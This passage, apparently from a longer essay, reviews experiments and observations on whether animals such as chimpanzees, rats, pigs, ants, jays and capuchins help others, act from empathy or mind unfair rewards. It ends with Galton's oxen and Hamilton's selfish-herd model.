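The same three researchers removed this limitation in 2012. They gave each helper seven objects, including a stick and a straw, and gave the partner a task that required one of those two. When the helpers could see the task, they tended to hand over the right tool. When an opaque panel blocked their view, they still gave something on request, but did not reliably choose the right tool. So their choices depended on seeing the task, not just on which object they liked best or on the partner's gestures.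 They seldom helped unless the partner asked. According to Mendonça and colleagues, Pan, the mother who later kept the apple for herself, was the only chimpanzee in that study who never helped without a request.

This is the best evidence from these experiments that chimpanzees can fit their help to another's goal. But the partner had a different task from the helper, not different tastes. A chimpanzee that had used both tools could simply hand over the one it would use for the partner's task itself. It would have to understand that the partner was trying to do something, but not that the partner might want something the helper didn't.

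*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes a study in which two orangutans could give each other tokens, some of which only the partner could exchange for food. Over time, they began to take into account the tokens' value to the partner. They also returned each other's favours, so a token that was valuable to the partner was indirectly valuable to the giver.

### Giving others what they like

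In 2013, Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues ran an experiment with Eurasian jays in which they made the giver's and the receiver's wants differ. Male Eurasian jays feed their mates during courtship. The researchers let a female eat her fill of one kind of insect larva, so that she then preferred another kind. The male, who had not eaten the same meal, then chose which kind to feed her.

If the male had watched the female eat, he tended to give her the kind of food she had not just eaten. When he could not see what she ate, his choices did not follow her preference. This suggests that he was not simply responding to how she behaved when he offered her food, because she could have shown her preference equally well in both conditions. Watching her also did not seem to change what he wanted to eat himself. In a 2014 follow-up, the researchers also changed the male's own preference by feeding him.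 His choices then shifted somewhat towards what he wanted, though he still took some account of what she wanted.

The jays may be attributing a desire to their mates, or they may be following a simpler rule, such as "give her something different from what I have just seen her eat". The rule would work in this experiment but fail with a female who always preferred mealworms. In either case, the male benefits from a well-fed mate who accepts him. Like the con man, he could know what she wants without giving it any weight for her sake.

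Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik gave human infants a similar problem in 1997. An adult tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of each child, looking delighted with one and disgusted by the other. She held out her hand between the two bowls and asked for some. Most of the children preferred crackers. The 14-month-olds gave her whatever they liked themselves, even if she had looked disgusted by it. The 18-month-olds gave her what she had seemed to enjoy, including broccoli.

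The younger children were willing to give food, but they chose what they liked themselves, which would have gone unnoticed if the adult had liked crackers too. The older children's success is harder to explain by projection, although a child could choose correctly by associating a bowl with a happy face, without understanding that a desire can last after the smile has gone. The task also cannot show whether the older children wanted to please the adult or only understood which food she was asking for.

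Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported a related ability in three bonobos in 2025. A person looked for a treat hidden under one of several cups, sometimes without having seen where it went. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and more quickly when he had not seen. They seem to have distinguished a knowledgeable partner from an ignorant one. But they got the treat if he found it, so they had a reason to inform him whether or not they cared about him.

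### What the designs can detect

All these experiments can detect preferences, the first of the four steps. They differ in what they can show about the next two.

| Design | Knows what another wants | Gives it positive weight | Treats it as a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial choice or feeding a group | No, if chooser and partner like the same food | Can show weight on what another gets | No |
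| Handing over the only object in reach | Barely | Yes, if habit and reward don't explain it | No |
| Choosing among several tools | Can show knowledge of a goal | Yes, if return favours and pestering don't explain it | No |
| Feeding someone with different tastes | Yes, unless a simple rule would do | Only if the giver gains nothing | No |
| Pointing for an ignorant partner | Shows knowledge of what the partner has seen | No, if the pointer gets the food | No |

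The last column is the same throughout because the partner always wants to receive something, and the chooser loses little or nothing by providing it. The chooser has little to gain by ignoring a claim, unlike the man who wanted his neighbour's bicycle.

An experimenter could try to set up a case more like the bicycle. Suppose a hungry chimpanzee finds a piece of banana that a lower-ranking companion has put down, and an identical piece that belongs to nobody. The companion is out of sight and cannot find out who took its piece. A chimpanzee that ate both would show no respect for the companion's wish to keep its food. If it regularly ate only the unowned piece, it might be respecting that wish, but the experimenter would have to rule out that it was avoiding the companion's smell or following a habit learned from being bitten.

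## Experiments on distress and rescue in monkeys, rats, pigs and ants

A chimpanzee that picks the selfish token leaves its partner no worse off than before. In other studies, experimenters have hurt the companion or shut it in a trap. An animal that goes hungry to spare another a shock seems to care more than slightly about the other's welfare. But distress can spread from one animal to another, so an animal upset by another's squeals may stop them to relieve its own distress rather than to help.

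### Going hungry to spare another

Church (1959), in *Emotional Reactions of Rats to the Pain of Others*, studied rats that had learned to press a lever for food. When pressing also shocked a neighbouring rat, they pressed less, though the effect soon wore off. The effect was stronger in rats that had earlier been shocked at the same time as another rat. Those rats may have learned to expect pain themselves when a neighbour squealed, in which case they pressed less out of fear rather than concern for the other rat.

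*"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys* (Masserman, Wechkin and Terris, 1964) describes an experiment on 15 monkeys that had learned to pull two chains for food. The researchers then wired one chain so that pulling it also shocked another monkey they could see. Ten of the 15 came to favour the other chain, although this meant getting about half as much food. Two more pulled neither chain, one for five days and the other for twelve. Monkeys were more likely to avoid giving shocks if they knew the other monkey or had been shocked themselves.

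The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a rival explanation, that the monkeys found the victim's reaction harder to bear than hunger. Twelve days without pulling a chain shows a strong motive, but it could have been either concern for the victim or aversion to its reaction. The two monkeys that gave up both chains are weaker evidence of concern than the ten that switched. The harmless chain would have fed them without hurting anyone, so they may have been afraid of the apparatus or unsure which chain caused the shock. Giving the monkeys a screen they could lower to hide the victim would have helped distinguish the two motives. If a monkey lowered the screen and went back to the full ration, it would have been avoiding its own discomfort.

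Rats will also work to stop unpleasant sounds that have nothing to do with a companion. In *"Altruism" in the Albino Rat*, Rice and Gainer (1962) found that rats would press a bar to lower another rat that was squealing and wriggling in a harness. A year later, in *Altruism or Arousal in the Rat?*, Lavery and Foley reported that rats pressed a bar more to switch off white noise than to switch off recorded squeals, so the rats in the first study may have been trying to stop the noise rather than acting out of sympathy.

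Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, measured roughly how much extra food it takes to overcome a rat's reluctance to shock another rat. Rats chose between two levers that gave food, one of which also shocked a neighbour. They used the harmful lever less than before, even when it gave twice as many pellets as the harmless one, but not when it gave three times as many. They avoided shocking strangers as well as familiar rats. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers deactivated part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region associated with empathy for pain in humans. This makes it more likely that the rats were reacting to the neighbour's pain and not just to a loud noise. But a rat that feels another's pain as its own has a selfish reason to prevent it, and "negative reinforcer" means only something that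 an animal will act to avoid or end.

### Opening the door for a cagemate

In *Helping a cagemate in need* (2011), Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason shut one rat in a plastic tube inside an arena where its cagemate roamed free. The free rat could release the other by tipping the tube's door over. Nobody trained the rats to do this, although the experimenter opened the door halfway if the free rat had not opened it by a set time. By the end of 12 daily sessions, 23 of the 30 free rats regularly opened the door within a few minutes. Only 5 of 40 control rats did so when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. Some of these controls had a free cagemate on the other side of a screen, so having a companion out of reach was not enough to make them open a tube.

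In another test, the arena held a second tube with five chocolate chips in it. The free rats opened both tubes about equally quickly. They could have eaten all the chocolate, but on average they ate 3.5 chips and left the rest to their cagemates, while rats with no cagemate to free ate 4.8. The sharing may not have been deliberate, because a rat that opens both tubes promptly will have a cagemate beside it as it eats, whether or not it wants to share. In *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021) gave rats repeated choices between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat. The rats worked for both, but the researchers did not replicate the altruistic sharing.

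Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues favoured empathy as the motive, but their conclusion was more cautious than their paper's title. They thought the rats acted to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Matthew Campbell, who studied empathy in chimpanzees, explained the first possibility in the Science News article *He's no rat, he's my brother*. He said that opening the door ends the trapped rat's distress, which ends the helper's too. The researchers doubted that the free rats were just trying to stop alarm calls, since they found such calls in only about 15 percent of the recordings they sampled. That is a reasonable argument against noise as the motive, but a trapped cagemate might upset a free rat without calling.

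### Whether the rats want company

A free rat may also open the door because it wants somebody to play with. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the tube so that its door released the trapped rat into a separate arena. Over about four weeks in each condition, nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept releasing a cagemate they could not then join, but stopped opening an empty tube.

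Silberberg and colleagues (2014) and Silva, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, tested rats that had never opened the door before. According to *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024), these rats did not keep opening it when the trapped rat escaped to a more distant chamber. The nine rats in 2011, which did keep opening it, may therefore have been continuing a habit they had formed when opening the door brought them company. Habit cannot be the whole explanation, because those nine rats stopped opening the empty tube. But an inexperienced rat that wanted to end its cagemate's distress should also have learned to open the door, unless the layout made it too hard to see what opening the door did.

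Nugroho and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the trapped rat needs help at all. Rats burrow, and a tube resembles a tunnel. In an experiment by Hachiga and colleagues, rats spent ten minutes locked in the same model of tube, and after their release they learned to press a lever to get back in. Nugroho's rats had been locked in during four sessions and still spent more time in and near the open tube than chance would predict.

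These results show that the tube itself is not very unpleasant to rats, but a rat that enters a tube willingly may still be distressed when it is locked in. The trapped rats in the 2011 experiment also had a companion moving about outside. The doubt is still serious, because a test of whether one animal relieves another's distress is of little use if the other is comfortable.

The empathy explanation fits even less well with a test by Kalamari and colleagues in which the distress was obvious. They put the partner in a much smaller cylinder, where it could not turn round, and it struggled, urinated and defecated. The free rats never pressed the lever that would have released it, and they avoided the cylinder. They may have been too upset to help, as people sometimes are at an accident, but keeping away is also the easiest option for an animal that only wants to feel better.

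### Wet rats and strange rats

Rats dislike being soaked, so trapping them in water may avoid the problem with tubes. Sato and colleagues (2015), in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*, put a rat in a pool and let its cagemate open a door to free it onto dry ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helpers learned to open the door faster if they had been in the water before. When food lay behind another door, they tended to free the cagemate first. They did not open the door for a dry cagemate, which is evidence against the idea that they only wanted company.

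Schwartz and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Does a rat release a soaked conspecific due to empathy?* Their rats also preferred releasing a wet companion to a dry one, but after further experiments the researchers attributed the preference to increased social contact and the attraction of being near a pool. This explanation is possible even though Sato's rats avoided getting soaked, because a rat may dislike being in the water and still be drawn to the edge.

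Rats are also selective about whom they free. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) found that rats released strangers of their own strain but not strangers of another strain. After living with one rat of the other strain, they released strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain. So neither kinship nor a wish to stop any rat's distress explains whom they help.

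A brain study by Bartal and Daniela Kaufer, described by Stanford University, suggests why rats help some trapped rats and not others. Brain regions that the researchers associate with empathy became active when a rat saw any trapped rat, including those it did not help. If this activity reflects shared distress, then shared distress is not enough to make a rat help. Activity also surged in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, but only when the trapped rat was familiar or of a familiar breed. The surge might reflect concern for the trapped rat, but it might equally reflect the prospect of its company.

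### Unconscious companions

In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (2025), Wenjian Sun and colleagues put a mouse with an anaesthetised companion, which could give no distress signals. The mouse first sniffed and groomed its companion, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue, which opened the companion's airway and helped it wake sooner. The biting and pulling began only after the companion had been motionless for some time, and stopped when it started to move. They were more common between mice that knew each other.

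The anaesthetised mouse does not squeal or struggle, so the helper can't be trying to silence it. The helper also stops when its help is no longer needed, as it would if it were trying to revive its companion. But the researchers describe the actions as stereotyped, and mice did the same to dead companions. A mouse with an inborn tendency to lick and bite any limp companion until it moved would behave in much the same way. The helper might also find a limp companion unsettling in itself.

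### Pigs that release group mates

Moscovice, Eggert and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test on a farm animal, described in *Spontaneous helping in pigs is mediated by helper's social attention*. They tested 75 young pigs in eight groups, keeping them in their home pens so that helpers had plenty of company and other things to do. The researchers attached two compartments to the pen, each with a mesh window and a door that a pig outside could open by lifting a handle with its snout. All but one pig opened a door at least once during five days of practice.

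The researchers took one pig away for several minutes, which pigs find stressful, and then put it in one of the two compartments. Its group mates released it within 20 minutes in 64 of 75 trials, usually in about two minutes. They also opened the empty compartment in 68 percent of trials, so the doors themselves accounted for much of their interest, but they were quicker and more likely to open the occupied one. They had shown no preference between the compartments before the trapped pig arrived. They were as ready to release unrelated pigs as siblings.

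Trapped pigs were more likely to get out soon if they screamed, squealed or tried to escape. If this distress had spread to the helpers, they should have been stressed too. After 50 of the releases, the researchers measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the saliva of the helper and the pig it had freed. The freed pigs averaged 7.3 nanograms per millilitre and the helpers 3.9, which was no higher than the trapped pigs' level before the test. In addition, 10 of the 15 pigs that got out in under a minute had given no measurable distress signals.

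The helpers were therefore probably not trying to relieve their own distress. But Moscovice and colleagues think the low cortisol also counts against concern for the other pig, since they would expect a concerned helper to show moderate arousal. Most helpers entered the compartment within a minute of opening it, often after the other pig had left, so they may have wanted to find out what had been happening inside. Most also touched the freed pig with their snouts, so they may have been interested in that particular pig too.

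### Ants that dig, bite and amputate

In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, use precisely directed rescue behavior to free entrapped relatives* (2009), Nowbahari and colleagues tied an ant down with nylon thread, partly buried it in sand, and put five ants from one colony near it. If the victim was an active nestmate, the others dug away the sand, pulled at its legs and bit the thread that held it. The ants did not rescue ants from other colonies, ants of another species, prey, or a nestmate chilled until it stopped moving. A chemical call for help could set off digging and pulling, but it less easily explains how the ants aimed their bites at the thread.

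In 2017 Erik Frank and his colleagues reported that Matabele ants, which raid termite nests in Africa, carry injured nestmates home. Other ants then lick the wounds. In a 2018 experiment, about 80 percent of injured ants died within a day when the researchers prevented this treatment, compared with about 10 percent of treated ants. The ants leave the worst injured behind, apparently because they keep thrashing when others try to pick them up. By 2023 the team had found that the ants put more antimicrobial secretion on infected wounds than on clean ones.

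In 2024 Frank and colleagues reported that Florida carpenter ants bite off a nestmate's leg at the base if the wound is in the upper part of the leg, but only clean the wound if it is lower down. The choice suits the injury, since amputations by the researchers saved ants with upper wounds but not ants with lower ones, probably because infection from a lower wound spreads before an amputation can stop it. So an animal can adjust its help to the victim's condition without reasoning about the victim, and perhaps without feeling anything for it.

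### What the ants show about the rats

*Pro-sociality without empathy* (2012), by Vasconcelos, Hollis, Nowbahari and Kacelnik, two of whom had worked on the ants, compares the ant and rat experiments. Both animals pull at the victim's limbs or tail and then bite at whatever is holding it, according to the University of Oxford's *Rat and ant rescues 'don't show empathy'*. Researchers had attributed the rats' behaviour to empathy, but not the ants'. If ants can pass a rescue test without empathy, passing it does not show that rats have empathy.

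This argument is sound, but its conclusion is limited. It does not show that rats, or even ants, lack empathy, or that the two animals must have the same motive. A thermostat and a chilly tenant can both turn on the heating, but we have other reasons to think that only the tenant feels cold.

Some rodent researchers offer reasons to think that rats help each other out of concern rather than self-interest. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues point out that human empathy depends on brain and hormonal systems that other social mammals share. A review, *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, adds that rats release trapped partners less often after receiving a drug that reduces anxiety. But a calmer rat also has less distress of its own to relieve, so the drug finding doesn't favor concern over self-interest as the explanation.

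Kacelnik wants proof of a helper's goal. Researchers can get it by making the outcome worthless, or changing what the action does, and seeing whether the animal adjusts its behavior. Four such changes would help distinguish the motives.

| Change to the test | Helper wants company | Helper wants to relieve its own distress | Helper wants the other to be better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed companion goes to another room | Stops helping | Still helps | Still helps |
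| Helper can get out of sight and hearing | Still helps | Leaves | Still helps |
| Companion is content in the tube | Lets it out | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Companion is calmer if left alone | Approaches | Keeps away | Keeps away |

An animal that frees another may be acting out of concern or relieving its own distress. Experimenters can separate these motives only by giving it a chance to escape. They have tried this with adolescent rats by opening or closing a door to a dark area. All the free rats but one learned to release their trapped cagemates, but they took much longer when they could escape. The result suggests that relief is not the only motive, though the rats may have entered the dark area simply because rats like dark places. Struggling by the trapped rat did not make the free rat release it sooner, but exploring by either rat did. This is hard to reconcile with relief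 or concern as the main motive, and seems closer to curiosity or play.

In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Albert Newen and colleagues respond to the dispute by giving each species a profile with several dimensions, rather than a yes-or-no answer. Ruhr University Bochum (2026) reports that rats did moderately well at registering another's emotion and situation, and were clearly flexible, but registered almost nothing of another's mental states apart from the main emotion. Newen calls their helping empathy, though of a different type from human empathy. The profile makes it easier to describe how rats differ from people, but it still depends on how one interprets the door-opening. Even if Newen's interpretation is right, a rat may notice that its cagemate is upset without having any idea what the cagemate wants.

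## Experiments on unequal reward and on punishing others

People can care about fair treatment without feeling any sympathy, so some researchers have looked for a sense of fairness in animals separately from helping. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested whether capuchin monkeys mind getting less than a companion for the same work. Two monkeys sat side by side, separated by mesh, and took turns handing back a granite token in exchange for food. They readily traded tokens for cucumber but much preferred grapes.

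CBS News' *Even Monkeys Believe In Fair Play* reported that the five females in the study failed to trade their token for food only 5 percent of the time when both monkeys in a pair got cucumber. When one got a grape for her token, the other monkey's failure rate rose to 40 percent, and when one got a grape for doing nothing, it rose to 80 percent. Some monkeys threw the token, and some gave their cucumber to the monkey that already had a grape.

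The monkeys also refused more often when Brosnan put a grape in the empty compartment where the partner usually sat, so seeing better food out of reach was enough to make them reject cucumber. These refusals became rarer during a session, whereas refusals became more common when a partner was eating the grapes, which suggests that the partner mattered too. However, with only five animals, neither trend could reach the usual level of statistical significance.

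### Objecting to getting more

Refusing the cucumber made the rewards less equal, because the partner kept her grape and the monkey that refused got nothing. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the monkey should have eaten the cucumber however much she disliked getting less than her partner. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* compares her to people in the impunity game, a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer keeps his share even if the responder rejects the offer. People who reject an offer in that game may be protesting, and perhaps the monkey was too.

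If so, she was protesting about her own treatment. A waiter who complains when a colleague gets more of the tips, but pockets the larger share when he can, is defending his own interests and showing no regard for his colleague's. The decisive evidence of regard for others would be an animal that objects when it gets more than its partner. Brosnan told CBS News that the monkeys with the grapes didn't react at all, which she thought probably meant that their sense of fairness was still very different from ours.

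Other studies mostly agree that animals don't object to getting more than a partner. In *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, monkeys showed more stress and aggression after getting less than a partner, but no more after getting the larger share than after an equal one. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities*, found that nine chimpanzees cared only about getting as much as possible for themselves. The review *Inequity aversion in dogs* notes one exception, a 2010 experiment by Brosnan and colleagues in which chimpanzees refused grapes more often when their partner got only carrot.

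Even if a chimpanzee turned down a grape when its neighbour got something worse, its motive would be unclear, since it might only fear the neighbour's envy. Failing to object to getting more also doesn't show a lack of concern for others. In every culture studied, children will give something up to avoid getting less than another child, but they generally start objecting to getting more at a later age, and only in some cultures. A young child who keeps the larger share may still be upset when another child is hurt.

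### Disappointment with the experimenter

A monkey may also refuse cucumber because she was hoping for a grape, without comparing herself with her partner. *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (Engelmann, Clift and colleagues, 2017) suggests that such animals are disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given them something better.

Researchers tested nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. A chimpanzee took a tool from an apparatus that held one good and one poor piece of food. Either a person or a machine then moved the poor piece within the chimpanzee's reach and the good piece out of reach. The chimpanzee had to put the tool back to eat. Some chimpanzees dealt only with the person and others only with the machine. Each had two sessions beside a partner that got the good food, and two beside an empty room.

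The chimpanzees refused food 26.1 percent of the time when the person handed it out and 2.4 percent when the machine did. With the person, they refused more often when there was no partner. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that seeing a rival eat made it harder to turn food down. If the chimpanzees minded getting less than a partner, they should have refused more often when a partner was there, whoever or whatever handed out the food.

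These results are strong evidence against the idea that these chimpanzees were comparing rewards. They are weaker evidence that the chimpanzees were disappointed, because none experienced both the person and the machine, and a few stubborn animals in one small group could have produced much of the difference. The chimpanzees may also have been holding out for something better, which makes sense with a person but not with a machine. Engelmann and colleagues reply that the animals rarely begged or threw the tool, and usually moved away.

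If the chimpanzees were disappointed in the person, they expected something of people that they didn't expect of machines. This is more like expecting a brother to repay a loan than expecting a bus to arrive at nine, though each chimpanzee's expectation was still about what it would get itself.

### Pooling the experiments

In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) collected the original data from 23 experiments in which an animal could accept or refuse a reward, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. The table shows how much each condition multiplied the odds of a refusal, with 95 percent ranges in brackets. A figure of 1 means no effect.

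| Comparison | All species | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 0.93 (0.53–1.67) | 1.45 (0.75–2.66) |
| Better food shown or given to partner, against neither | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 1.73 (0.96–3.40) | 2.66 (0.74–10.2) |
| Partner treated better, against better food only shown | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) | 0.92 (0.51–1.89) | 1.39 (0.86–2.29) |

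If an animal would otherwise refuse 10 percent of the time, a factor of 1.29 raises that to about 13 percent, and a factor of 1.67 to about 16 percent. The last comparison matters most because it separates the effect of a partner receiving better food from the effect of just seeing better food. Across all species, whether the partner received the better food made no difference.

This is good evidence against a strong, widespread dislike of getting less than a partner, but a weaker dislike remains possible. The capuchin figures in the last row come from only 30 monkeys and are compatible with a partner's better reward more than doubling the odds of a refusal. Ritov and colleagues also left out experiments in which two animals had worked together for the food, where fairness might matter most. They excluded all the dog studies because researchers usually measure how many commands a dog obeys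 before it gives up.

Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, found a positive result soon afterwards. They repeated one of the 23 experiments with six bonobos and combined the new data with the original results for bonobos. The odds that a bonobo would trade its token were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better. Both foods were in view in each condition, so the bonobos were not just reacting to the sight of grapes.

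The researchers then repeated Engelmann's experiment. The bonobos refused most often when the machine gave a partner the better food, which neither version of the disappointment explanation predicts. But when a person handed out the food, they did not refuse more often beside a partner, although a person had also handed it out in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. Only three bonobos were tested with the machine, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

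In the first experiment, the bonobos also seemed to tolerate unequal rewards better when the partner was one they often groomed, though this effect was statistically unstable. If the effect is real, the bonobos may have been pleased for their partners, or they may have expected to share the rewards.

### Chimpanzees in ultimatum games

In an ultimatum game, a responder can reject the proposer's offer, which leaves both with nothing. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, had 11 chimpanzees play a simple version for raisins. The proposer chose one of two trays and pulled it halfway towards the cages. The responder could accept by pulling it the rest of the way, or reject by leaving it for a minute. One tray always had eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder (8/2), and the split on the other tray varied.

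| Alternative to 8/2 | Proposers choosing 8/2 | 8/2 offers rejected | Alternative offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | – | 11% | – |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% | 44% |

People reject an 8/2 offer most often when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and hardly ever when the alternative was 10/0. The chimpanzees showed no such pattern. Jensen and colleagues concluded that, at least in this game, chimpanzees act in their own interest and are not sensitive to fairness in the way humans are.

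The chimpanzees could see what the other animal would get, because when tested alone they could pick the tray with more food in the partner's dish and walk round to eat it. But poor self-control may have hidden some objections. Responders accepted more than half of the offers that gave them nothing, and in separate trials they sometimes pulled a rod that brought them no food. If they pulled because they could not resist, they would be unlikely to give up two raisins to protest an offer.

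Their behaviour during the game suggests that they didn't much mind the offers, though. Responders had tantrums or made displays in less than 2 percent of trials. The same animals had done so 40 percent of the time in an earlier experiment in which they had food taken away.

Darby Proctor and her colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2013, that chimpanzees divide rewards much as people do. In their experiment, one chimpanzee, the proposer, chose between a token worth the same amount of food to both animals and one worth more to the proposer. The partner then had to hand the token to the experimenter before either could eat. Proposers mostly chose the equal token when they needed the partner's cooperation, but preferred the selfish one when the partner had no say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such work has suggested that chimpanzees may adjust to what their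 partners expect.

Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement. Jensen's proposers had the raisins in front of them and may have found it hard not to go for the larger pile, whereas Proctor's chose between tokens. Handing over a token may also have made it clearer to the proposer that it needed the partner's help. Proctor's team also compared a partner that could refuse with one that could not, while Jensen and colleagues varied only the alternative offer.

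The results of the two experiments are more alike for responders than for proposers. Responders in Proctor's game accepted every offer, including the selfish ones, so they showed no sign of minding unfairness, and proposers never lost food by being greedy. If proposers still made equal offers because they feared a refusal, they were protecting their own food, as a selfish human proposer would.

### Wrongs done to somebody else

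In third-party punishment, one animal punishes another for wronging a third, for example by stealing its food. This bears on the moral question because an animal that punishes with nothing to gain may be responding to how others ought to behave. De Waal found little sign of such disinterested judgement in apes.

In 2012, Katrin Riedl and her colleagues tested whether chimpanzees punish those who steal from others. A chimpanzee could stop a thief from eating stolen food. Dominant chimpanzees did so when the food had been theirs, but not when it had belonged to another animal, even a relative. Because they retaliated on their own behalf, they evidently knew how to punish a thief and were sometimes willing to, which makes this negative result more informative than most. But some critics think such tests are too narrow to detect every form punishment might take, such as refusing to groom the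 thief the next day.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the behavior of cleaner wrasses as arguably the clearest case of third-party punishment in animals. These fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer to eat the clients' mucus, which harms the clients. When a female takes mucus, the male working with her chases her away. But a bitten client tends to swim off, and the male then loses his meal too, so he has his own interest in punishing her.

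In a 2015 experiment by Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and her colleagues, captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of infanticide than at other videos. They had no stake in what happened, because the animals in the videos were strangers. The researchers suggested that chimpanzees may notice when others break a norm, but react emotionally only when it happens in their own group.

The chimpanzees did not generally become more agitated during the infanticide videos, which counts against both alarm and outrage as explanations. To test whether they were just surprised, researchers could also show them a video of an infant hurt by a falling branch, which is equally unusual and distressing but involves no wrongdoer. If the chimpanzees looked at that video for just as long, their interest in the infanticide videos would not be evidence of a norm.

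### Whether bystanders have to punish

Some researchers, including Riedl and Powell, hold that there are no social norms without third-party punishment. Others make the weaker claim that only third-party punishment is good evidence of a norm, because an animal that reacts to its own mistreatment may be defending a personal preference. The weaker claim is more plausible, since a norm might exist even if nobody broke it while researchers were watching.

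Kristin Andrews, Evan Westra and others deny that third-party punishment is necessary for a norm. People may be less eager to punish on behalf of strangers than they appear in laboratory games, and their readiness to do so varies between cultures. Under the wider definition these researchers use, rewards can also maintain a norm. In an office where everyone washes their own mugs, for example, people may like a new colleague better for doing the same and say nothing to one who doesn't.

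Third-party punishment is an even less reliable sign of concern for others. Bees police their nestmates, and a man may join in beating a thief because he enjoys fighting. A timid woman might never confront a thief, but still comfort the victim and refuse to take anything that wasn't hers. In Riedl's experiment, a chimpanzee that behaved like her would have been recorded as doing nothing.

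## Observation of cattle herds and primate groups

An animal in a herd or troop can show regard for a companion in many ways, whereas a laboratory test usually allows only one, such as pulling a handle. The animal may have known its companions for years. Observers can also study species that few people have tested, such as cattle.

### Galton's oxen

In February 1871, the month *The Descent of Man* appeared, Darwin's cousin Francis Galton published an article on gregariousness in cattle and in men. Darwin called it "very good" in *Abstract of Galton, Gregariousness in Cattle, and in Man*. According to Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, Galton had spent more than a year among the half-wild cattle of Damaraland, in what is now Namibia, and had ridden an ox for a whole journey.

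In *Gregarious and Slavish Instincts*, a chapter of his 1883 book that reworks the article, Galton says these cattle showed one another more spite and disgust than fondness. Monkeys enjoy company for its games and fights, but an ox stayed self-absorbed in the middle of its herd. Yet an ox that the herdsmen had separated from the herd showed "every sign of mental agony", strained to get back, and then plunged into the middle of the others.

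Galton attributed this to lions. A grazing ox has its head in the grass for much of the day and cannot keep watch, but in a herd some animal is nearly always looking up, and if it starts or cries out, the rest take alarm. Herders looked for oxen that grazed apart, because these made good leaders for a draught team, but only about one in fifty was independent enough. Galton thought lions kept such animals rare by taking the oxen that grazed apart, which were exposed at the side and rear.

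He found support in cattle whose ancestors had lived for generations without large predators. These cattle were more self-reliant, and English oxen, for example, were far less gregarious. This evidence is weaker than he thought, because English farmers had been choosing which cattle to breed for centuries, so the absence of large predators was not the only difference between the herds.

Galton's oxen clearly needed company, and they were sensitive to one another's alarm. But an ox that jumps at the smell of a lion may warn the whole herd without meaning to.

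### The selfish herd

A century later, the biologist W. D. Hamilton took up Galton's explanation in *Geometry for the Selfish Herd* (1971), where he opposed the view that animals evolved to gather in groups because gathering benefits the population or species. He imagined frogs around the edge of a circular pond. A snake will come up at some unknown point and eat the nearest frog. Each frog therefore has a "domain of danger", the stretch of edge that is nearer to it than to any other frog. Its length is half the distance between the frog's two neighbours.

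Suppose the edge is 100 metres long and the snake is equally likely to appear anywhere along it. Five frogs, A to E, sit at the 0, 10, 40, 48 and 70 metre marks. Frog B has neighbours at 0 and 40 metres, so its domain is 20 metres long and its risk is 20 percent. Moving between the same two neighbours does not reduce its risk, because the distance between them stays the same. But if B jumps into the 8-metre gap between C and D, its domain shrinks to 4 metres and its risk falls to 4 percent.

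| Frog | Position | Risk before B jumps | Risk after B jumps to 44 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 20% | 35% |
| B | 10 m | 20% | 4% |
| C | 40 m | 19% | 22% |
| D | 48 m | 15% | 13% |
| E | 70 m | 26% | 26% |

The snake still eats one frog, so B has only shifted the danger to other frogs, mostly to A. Frog A now has good reason to jump too. If every frog keeps doing this, they end up in a heap, although none of them likes the others or gains anything from the heap as a whole.

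Field studies support the basic idea. In *Safety in numbers*, Foster describes watching insects on the surface of the sea in the Galapagos with John Treherne. The insects lived in groups of one to over a hundred. Small fish attacked large and small groups about equally often, so an insect in a group of 100 was about 100 times less likely to be attacked than one alone. Alta De Vos and Justin O'Riain later towed decoy seals behind a boat among great white sharks and varied the distances between the decoys. The sharks attacked decoys with larger domains of danger more often. Sheep are among the animals that draw closer together under threat, according to *Collective Motion as an Ultimate Effect in Crowded Selfish Herds*.

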